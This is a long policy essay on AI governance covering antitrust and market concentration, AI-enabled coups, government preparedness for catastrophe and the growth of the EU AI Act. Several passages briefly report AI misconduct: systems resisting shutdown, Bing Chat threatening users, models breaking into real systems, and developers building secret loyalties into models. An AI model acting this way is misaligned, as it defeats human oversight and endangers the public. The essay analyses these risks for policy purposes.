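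The panel's first report, published in July 2026, found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. Gill's warning about dependence came at the report's launch. IISD (2026), a research institute on sustainable development, says the panel also found that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. Governments discussed the report in Geneva that month, under themes that included safe AI and closing the gap between countries. But neither the panel nor the dialogue can order developers to do anything.

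Public opinion doesn't divide neatly between North and South either. Lisa-Maria Neudert and colleagues analyzed a 2019 poll from 142 countries in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (2020). Nearly half of the people in both Latin America and North America expected AI to do mostly harm over the next 20 years, compared with about a tenth in East Asia. The question didn't separate job loss from human extinction, so the answers don't show which harm people in any region would put first.

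## Corporate concentration and antitrust as the alternative priority

People in rich countries also worry about depending on a few AI companies. The AI Now Institute, Meredith Whittaker and others argue that the danger of AI comes mainly from who owns it, and that governments should restrain the owners instead of worrying about AI that acts on its own. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* says the question that matters is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, linked to Microsoft's, is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful.

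Around 2012, researchers realized they could greatly improve AI models by giving existing algorithms more data and computing power. A few large companies already had the most of both, and they quickly hired the people who knew how to use them. AI Now concludes that the "bigger-is-better" approach suits those companies' interests, and that talk of artificial general intelligence makes their plans look inevitable.

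### Where power gathers

Power can gather at several layers of the industry. Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Most of that power belongs to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts their combined share at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is high, but well below the 90% that El Louadi attributes to just four firms. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, three-quarters of it on chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

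OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, some of which compete with them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Newcomers would struggle to build their own infrastructure, given that the largest cloud companies will spend a projected $770 billion on buildings and equipment this year (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups. That figure exaggerates their dominance of model sales because it leaves out Google. AI Now's 2025 claim that the industry lacked a consistent revenue stream is out of date. By August 2026, the two companies' combined revenue had reached an annual rate of $105 billion (Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*). They were still spending far more than they earned.

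Control of data is harder to express as a market share. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) notes that Google made more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020, partly to track people across the web. Google also pays for distribution, including an estimated $20 billion to Apple in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari.

ChatGPT attracted a billion monthly users without a deal of that kind. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares visits to six chatbots in September, while *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports a much lower share in June. Such a large gap must come mostly from differences in what the analysts counted, so neither figure is safe to use alone.

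### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of every company's percentage market share. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a hundred companies of equal size score 100.

The cloud market is a good example because Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives shares for more than 20 companies.

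| Company | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve others | About 1% each | 12 |
| Total | About 90% | About 1,360 |

The remaining companies are too small to add much to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Under the merger guidelines that US agencies issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, so cloud computing falls short. The market has also become slightly less concentrated over the past year. The three leaders held 63% of it a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and now hold 61%, the same as in 2023.

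When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their market shares. In the cloud market, a merger of Amazon and Microsoft would add 988 points. Google's purchase of Anthropic would add only 64, even though it would combine two of the leading developers of AI models. An authority that looked only at the cloud market would therefore miss most of that deal's effect on competition.

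The other layers look much more concentrated. Nvidia's share alone adds at least 3,600 points to the index if the market is AI computing power. ChatGPT's share adds more than 6,500 by the September estimate and less than 2,500 by the June one. The index also treats companies as independent when they may not be. Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030.

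### Remedies and what authorities have done

Merger control lets an authority stop a purchase before the companies combine, which is much easier than separating them later. But a cloud company can gain influence over an AI developer without buying it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and by March 2025 had decided that none qualified for a merger investigation.

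Limits on exclusive partnerships would address such deals directly, for instance by banning cloud companies from requiring developers to buy computing power only from them. The US Federal Trade Commission studied the same three partnerships and found, in a January 2025 staff report, that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and that some investors gained access to sensitive information. The staff warned that this could make it harder to switch providers, but they did not accuse any company of breaking the law or impose any limits. Developers have since found other suppliers anyway, and Anthropic, for example, now rents computing power from SpaceX.

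Interoperability rules require a dominant company to make its products work with those of its rivals, but they don't change who owns the company. A customer could then move data to another cloud cheaply, or a phone owner could give a rival's assistant the same abilities as Google's. In January 2026 the European Commission began specifying how Google must comply with the Digital Markets Act's requirements to open Android to rival AI services and share search data. In November 2025 it had opened investigations into whether the act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Britain gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows the regulator to set rules for Google's conduct.

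Separation goes further by making a company sell a business or run it independently. American courts have found in two cases that Google broke antitrust law, but refused to order separation in either. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying to be the default search engine. A year later he declined to ban the payments, partly because he thought AI was already threatening that monopoly. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising technology business and ordered changes to its conduct instead.

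Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, thinks the judges let Google keep the tools it had used illegally. ChatGPT's growth somewhat supports Mehta's reasoning, though Hale reports that consumers are increasingly choosing Google's Gemini.

Neither case is necessarily over. In July the government asked an appeals court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling, arguing that it competed on merit (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Both sides requested a hearing as early as December 9 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The Justice Department has also kept the option to appeal the advertising decision (Law360's *DOJ Touts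 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*).

The Google search case began in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so antitrust suits may be too slow to shape a market that changes so quickly. Both rulings against Google came after the extinction warnings of 2023, which counts against El Louadi's claim that talk of extinction wins dominant companies immunity from antitrust law.

Public computing would reduce dependence on these companies without a lawsuit. A government buys chips and lets universities and small companies use them cheaply, as India does. But at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 46 times India's 38,000. A program of India's size can support research and local products, but it can't create a rival to OpenAI.

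### Do frontier-risk rules entrench large companies?

Critics of frontier-risk laws argue that large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't. If compliance cost $10 million a year, for example, it would take 2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.02% at one with $50 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic each have annualized revenue of about $50 billion in 2026.

Size thresholds address much of this objection. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition have all passed $500 million in annualized revenue, but those duties would not apply unless they also trained a model above the computing threshold. A company just above both thresholds would still carry a heavier burden than OpenAI relative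 to its size, but it would already be spending so much on chips that safety paperwork would be a minor obstacle.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that these laws mainly protect large companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that announced in 2025 that it would campaign against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, also helped fund the group, so the opposition was not limited to large companies. Anthropic is the main exception. It endorsed SB 53 and in 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Anthropic already published safety plans, so SB 53 required little change from it but made its rivals publish them too. Its support is therefore consistent with the entrenchment claim, but also with a sincere belief in the rules.

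The claim is stronger for limits on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. SB 53 doesn't forbid open models, but if the stalled Senate draft became law, officials might be especially quick to block them because they can't be withdrawn once released. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a ban would remove serious competitors.

Whittaker doubts that open models do much to spread power. In AI Now Institute's *Open Source*, she says they help users adapt a model or keep data private, but that running them still takes huge amounts of data, labor and infrastructure, and that they don't challenge the largest companies' reach. If she is right, limiting open models would entrench those companies less than other critics fear. It would still hurt a hospital that wants to run a model without sending patient records to a cloud company.

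### Would more competition make AI less safe?

Some people who worry about catastrophe have the opposite fear, that competition will make developers less careful. A developer with a four-month lead can spend an extra month on safety tests and still release its model first, but one with a two-week lead cannot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams can move faster by taking more risks. In their model, adding teams could increase the danger, and so could letting teams know how close their rivals were.

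The model assumes that a team with fewer rivals will use its spare time for safety, but a monopolist might not. According to Vaheesan's account of the search ruling, Google protected its position by paying to be the default search engine instead of continuing to improve its product. Customers also can't leave a careless monopolist, and one flaw in its AI model would affect all of them.

The effect on the AI race also depends on the remedy. Separating Google's cloud business from its AI lab would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, although the lab might feel more pressure to earn money. Subsidizing several new frontier labs would add competitors. Rules that let customers move data between clouds would do little to speed up the race.

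Antitrust law conflicts with safety most directly when companies want to slow AI development together. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint pause in training could look like such an agreement. Companies would face less legal risk if a law required the pause. The AI employees who asked the US government in July 2026 for tools to slow development may therefore need legal as well as technical help from it.

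### When concentrated power is the catastrophe

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, studies how a small group could use AI to gain control of political and economic decisions in a country or the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025) explains how this could happen. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help. If AI systems did this work and obeyed one leader, that check would disappear. A developer could also build secret loyalties into systems that the army or civil service later adopts, or keep the most powerful model for itself.

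Whittaker's career shows how employee protest can check a company's power, a check that would disappear if AI trained to obey replaced the employees. She organized Google employees against a contract to build vision technology for military drones, and Google let the contract lapse after the protests. Google pushed her out in 2019, partly because of that organizing, according to Fast Company.

Most people would oppose such a takeover, but they would have to notice it in time. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on large-scale risks, that technology might change too fast for people to understand what was happening, or that powerful people might deliberately confuse them.

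Concentrated power could cause a catastrophe without any AI going rogue, so people who find rogue AI absurd can still take the risk seriously. Experts in the MIT Delphi study placed concentrated power among the most likely sources of catastrophe, but federal documents on AI rarely include detailed measures against it. The argument about ownership is therefore partly about catastrophic risk, though its supporters often present it as an alternative to that concern.

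Antitrust would help prevent a takeover, because a developer is less likely to keep a decisive advantage when it has several independent rivals. But market share is a poor measure of this danger. Five companies with 20% each would score 2,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and any one of them could still build a secret loyalty into the software that runs an army. The person seizing power might also be a president, who has authority over the officials who enforce antitrust law. Hadshar wants several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems, so that each can check the others.

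Preventing AI from going rogue would not settle who should control it, and research on controlling AI could make a coup either harder or easier. Techniques that detect a model's hidden goals might also reveal a secret loyalty to its developer's chief executive. A model that reliably does whatever its owner wants is less likely to go rogue, but it is also more useful to an owner attempting a coup.

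Better ownership would not solve the problem of rogue AI either. Antitrust could change the commercial pressure that may make companies careless, but a publicly owned lab could still make the kind of mistake that let Anthropic's models break into real systems.

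## Whether a focus on present harms leaves governments unprepared for catastrophe

Changing who owns a lab would not stop it from losing control of a model, so governments also need to know what to do if that happens. One explanation for their lack of preparation is that present harms take the attention and money needed to plan for a catastrophe, which is the reverse of the distraction argument. Testing this claim means estimating how much governments would have prepared if nobody had campaigned about bias, fraud or jobs.

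### How present harms could crowd out preparation

Lawmakers can hear from the parents of a child harmed by a chatbot, but an epidemic prevented by a safety test leaves no victims to testify. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models governments that keep moving analysts and money from prevention to visible crises until they can no longer plan ahead. The model assumes that very advanced AI already helps allocate public resources. Sahoo tests it only in simulations, so it describes how visible crises could displace prevention but doesn't establish whether they have.

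Demands for proof could also delay preparation, since nobody can count the victims of a disaster that hasn't happened. Calling the risks "speculative" may make planning for them look unserious. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the national security think tank CNAS, calls for federal planning for AI disasters but warns against policies "built solely on speculative fears". *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out that experts on terrorism and pandemics routinely prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing.

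A broad definition of safety could spread a small staff too thinly. The federal testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about $15 million a year. IFP, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000. At that cost, the budget would cover about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. Dividing them equally among the 24 risks in the MIT Delphi study would leave fewer than two people per risk.

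### Waiting for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that wait for strong evidence before regulating may never get it, because companies control much of the information. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with those in earlier disputes. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues objected to California's SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

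The resemblance doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong. By 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had already died, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophe. The tobacco and fossil-fuel cases also implicate industry more than campaigners for other causes, because companies encouraged doubt to protect their business. Casper and colleagues found that a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed industry ties. (The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.)

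People also use the demand for evidence against rules on present harms. Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford center, dismissed regulation of AI discrimination, saying there "hasn't been massive evidence" of a problem.

Some people who put present harms first ask for strong evidence of catastrophic risk, and Casper and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor as an example. This demand conflicts less with preparing for catastrophe than it seems to. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Uncertainty can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require the label now. Narayanan and Kapoor already support process rules such as accident reporting.

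Casper and colleagues listed 15 process goals, including model registration, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers, and checked seven jurisdictions against them in February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Fully in place | Partly in place | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
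| Britain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The United States, Britain and Canada had each met only one of the goals, having a government AI institute. Several American states have since passed frontier-risk laws that meet some of the others. The European Union had done the most, although its AI Act also regulates discrimination. This is some evidence against the claim that focusing on present harms leaves governments unprepared for catastrophe, though seven jurisdictions are too few to settle it. The goals also apply to every kind of risk, so a government that neglects them learns less about both bias and catastrophe.

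### Do voters reward prevention?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward governments for preparing for natural disasters. They combined county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of damage and federal spending. After removing national trends, they compared each county with itself in other years. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

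Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the president's party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote took about $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending won no measurable support, even when projects began and ended within one presidential term.

Yet preparedness was good value. Increasing it by 1% over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles:

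benefit per dollar = (0.105% × $47.0 billion) ÷ (1% × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

A levee keeps preventing damage in later cycles, though it wears out. Assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, Healy and Malhotra estimate a total benefit of about $15 per dollar spent.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone. It is also an average, and the next dollar would buy less if the government had already funded the best projects. We cannot use it to predict what a dollar of AI planning would achieve, because it is based on frequent disasters with recorded damage.

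The voting result may depend more on whether individuals receive money directly than on whether the money goes to relief or prevention. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not collective relief, such as clearing debris, and only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. Healy and Malhotra also note that the government invested heavily in airport security after the September 11, 2001, attacks, when the danger was obvious to everyone.

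*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about prevention. In its national surveys, large majorities of Americans supported more spending on prevention even when it required trade-offs, and preferred prevention to relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention. Real voters may never hear what a politician did to prevent a flood. The paper also cites research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

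Hypothetical candidates are easier to judge than real ones, because the survey tells people what each candidate has done. But Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. If they are right, a government might win votes by publicizing its plans for dealing with an AI disaster.

Neither study tests whether addressing one danger leaves governments less prepared for a different one. Healy and Malhotra compared relief and preparedness for the same disasters, whereas much work on present AI harms is itself preventive. For example, a rule that makes employers test hiring software protects people who haven't yet applied for a job.

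### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

Pandemics are a closer comparison than floods because they are rarer and can kill millions. The US government had plenty of warning before COVID-19. Flu pandemics had struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so the danger was not speculative. But the government never fully replaced the masks it used from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 pandemic, and in 2019 its simulation of a flu pandemic, Crimson Contagion, exposed confusion over which agencies were in charge.

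COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans. Congress spent trillions of dollars on relief but never provided most of the money for a $65 billion preparedness plan that the White House proposed in 2021.

Gilens and colleagues found strong support for prevention before the pandemic, at its height and after public interest had declined, so voters' indifference is a poor explanation. Competition from existing diseases, the nearest equivalent to present AI harms, doesn't explain it well either, because Congress was willing to spend far more than the plan would have cost, but on the emergency instead of on preventing the next one.

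### How ready is the US government for an AI disaster?

IFP says the federal government was "largely unprepared" in 2026 for the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hastily formed a task force. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work the administration gave it in 2025, and $26 million for a minimal version of that work. Representative Jay Obernolte put the figure at close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. These estimates depend on judgments about staffing, but all of them exceed CAISI's current $15 million.

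Governments have also done little planning for AI emergencies. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, says that no U.S. federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In February 2025, China listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks in its national emergency plan, the first country to do so, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site. China also requires labels on AI-generated content, so regulating a present harm did not keep it from planning for disasters, though it is unclear whether it could carry out the plan.

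Some of the gap comes from the catastrophic risk field itself. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says that policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of what "loss of control" means. Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute observed in May 2026 that researchers had worked extensively on prevention but very little on what to do once an AI is outside human control. Definitions of "catastrophe" also vary. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, far below the million deaths used in the MIT Delphi study. A government could accept the lower threshold and start planning without taking a view on extinction.

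### What caused the gap?

Work on present harms explains little of CAISI's weakness. The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary narrowed its focus to national security and foreign AI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new name, lists its current duties. They include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, comparing American and foreign systems, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. None concerns bias or jobs. If a broad definition of safety is stretching the staff, the extra work comes from competition with other countries.

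The center also has instructions to focus on "demonstrable risks". The examples do not include loss of control, so the phrase may limit preparation for dangers nobody has yet observed. But the wording reflects the priorities of the Trump administration, which had also dropped Biden's commitments on civil rights.

Hiring is another obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies, according to FedScoop. The center's director, Chris Fall, left only months after taking over, CyberScoop reported.

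Politics inside the administration also matters. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. The center has since listed an assessment of a Chinese model released that month, so any such order did not end all publication. The center's tests seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes that decision to a struggle among people close to the president.

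Some officials do take the danger seriously. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI. Many of the respondents had served in the Defense Department. They may worry more than colleagues who did not answer, but their concern has not produced a federal response plan.

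The claim that a focus on present harms leaves governments unprepared for catastrophe has more support in the states than in Congress. State committees left loss of control out of their reports on AI, though they also paid more attention to AI's benefits than to any present harm. In Congress, child safety displaced one AI session, a delay of a few weeks at most.

### The reply from people who put present harms first

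People who put present harms first can answer that they are losing too. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* shows a proposed cut of $487 million, or 40.2%, to a group of smaller agencies. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's list, the group includes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Commission on Civil Rights, but also trade agencies and others, so the percentage doesn't show how much civil rights enforcement alone would lose.

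The administration also closed the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office in 2025, according to *Homeland Security*, a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats of a bill that would fund the office again.

The president's budget request for 2027 would add $16 million to CAISI and cut about 30 times as much from the group that includes the civil rights agencies. We would expect smaller cuts to work on present harms if that work were taking money from preparation for catastrophe. CAISI's increase is also too small to be the main reason for the cut.

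The claim that a focus on present harms leaves governments unprepared for catastrophe would have stronger support if a safety institute had moved staff from testing AI models for weapons risks to testing them for bias because lawmakers demanded it. Nobody appears to have documented such a case in the United States.

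## Whether rules for present harms help build rules for catastrophic risk

Work on present harms might help governments prepare for catastrophe, and it does not seem to have left them unprepared. An agency that polices hiring software gains staff and legal powers, and lawmakers can give it new duties more easily than they can create another agency. Tools such as incident reporting and audits might also work on dangerous models. Groups that win one law together may campaign together for the next.

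### Cooperating without agreeing

Researchers proposed cooperation between the two groups well before the quarrels of 2023. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called them "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested reconciling them. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that each group needed the other. Policies and partnerships formed over privacy or bias could affect what happens with far more capable AI, and people working on those problems could use the long-term group's forecasts. But early policies could also do long-term harm, for example by writing a poor definition of AI into law.

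Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, question the division between near-term and long-term AI concerns. They replace it with four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. By separating these questions, they identify the lasting effects of existing AI, such as changes in what people expect to keep private, as a subject researchers have neglected. On this view, a privacy law can be a long-term measure even if the legislators who write it never think about superintelligence.

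*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) uses an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", to explain how people who disagree can still work together. In such an agreement, people settle on a policy without settling why it is right. One person might support limits on military AI to protect civilians, and another because they fear people will lose control of it. These agreements suit urgent problems where nobody can resolve the underlying dispute soon.

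Stix and Maas's best historical example is the campaign against missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s. Scientists agreed on specific goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarreled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost a chance to influence policy. A few selected cases can't show that unity or its absence caused these outcomes. Stix and Maas also warn that these agreements can break down as AI changes, or rest on principles too vague to guide anyone.

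*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) suggests that ordinary risk management could handle both kinds of risk. For example, a chemical company plans for a possible spill this year and for the day when its carbon-heavy business is no longer viable. It matches its effort to the size of each risk and makes sure its responses fit together. It can also acknowledge a risk and decide to tolerate it for now.

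This method gives both groups a common vocabulary, but they would still have to agree on the numbers. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate runaway AI as unlikely, which many people worried about extinction would dispute. Some critics reject the whole exercise. Emily Bender, for instance, has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

### When small harms add up

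*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that present harms could themselves cause a catastrophe if many of them together weaken society until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse. The paper calls this accumulative risk and distinguishes it from decisive risk, which comes from one sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. The table lists its main steps and the evidence each would need.

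| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes and personalized propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Long-term studies showing that people who see more AI content agree on fewer basic facts |
| Criminals turn hacked household devices into AI-run networks that attack infrastructure | Attack records showing that AI helps attackers more than defenders |
| Mass surveillance makes people afraid to speak and erodes trust in government | Comparisons of similar places with and without AI surveillance |
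| AI eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones appear | Employment figures showing a lasting net loss of work |
| An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents | Engineering tests of whether one attack could do this, and how long repairs would take |
| Markets crash, riots spread and distrust hampers the response | Evidence from past blackouts that distrust and unemployment slow recovery |
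| Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilization never recovers | A reason why no region could rebuild |

Researchers can start testing the first four steps now, because milder forms of those harms already exist. The last step is the hardest to support, since humanity survived the collapse of past societies. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and cites COVID-19. The pandemic showed how quickly disruption can spread, but the world recovered. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to validate models of how these harms reinforce one another. A weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe but not a permanent collapse, is more plausible because it doesn't need the last step.

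Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and a network of specialized regulators who share data to prevent an accumulative one. Rules for present harms would build much of that network. They would do less to prevent a decisive catastrophe, because a regulator of hiring software has no power over how a company trains its next model.

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) apply the accumulative argument to jobs. They cite a study that found 21% fewer job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release. They argue that inequality and the loss of work could destabilize society, and that people may lose influence over institutions that no longer need their labor. Their proposals include stronger unemployment insurance, retraining, and payment for creators whose work trains AI.

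Fewer job posts are weak evidence even for the fourth step in the table, because the workers may find other jobs. Hazra and colleagues offer little evidence for the later steps. Retraining could still be worth funding because it helps the workers. Hazra and colleagues also propose openly released models, which some people worried about catastrophe want to restrict.

### How the EU AI Act grew

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a law on present harms expanding to cover catastrophic risk. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and placed duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing. It had no obvious category for general-purpose models, which can be put to many different uses.

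Member states began discussing general-purpose AI later that year, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the gap hard to ignore. The European Parliament added duties for the models themselves in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead, which threatened to delay the whole act, but negotiators reached a deal in December. The act took effect on August 1, 2024. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control, and to report serious incidents.

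The original bill probably helped, because lawmakers already had a draft and a negotiating process when ChatGPT appeared. Groups on both sides, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute, also urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI, much as Stix and Maas had recommended. But ChatGPT may have been the main cause, and without the original bill the EU might have written a separate law for such models.

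On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but gives the date as September 1. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement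 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Meanwhile, the EU postponed many of its original rules. Under a deal reached in May 2026, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing will apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the necessary standards and support measures were not ready. The duties for the largest models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review. The EU still acted against at least one present harm. Its ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026.

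The AI Office is therefore enforcing rules on the most capable models before national regulators have any experience with the high-risk rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their main contact for enforcement. Experience with the most capable models may end up helping regulators address present harms, rather than the other way around. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will also supervise AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Staff who learn to inspect those models could later use that knowledge in discrimination cases.

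### What American drug law learned from disasters

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The 1906 drug law did not require safety tests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had mislabeled it. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. Congress had been considering a stronger law since 1933 and passed it in 1938, requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

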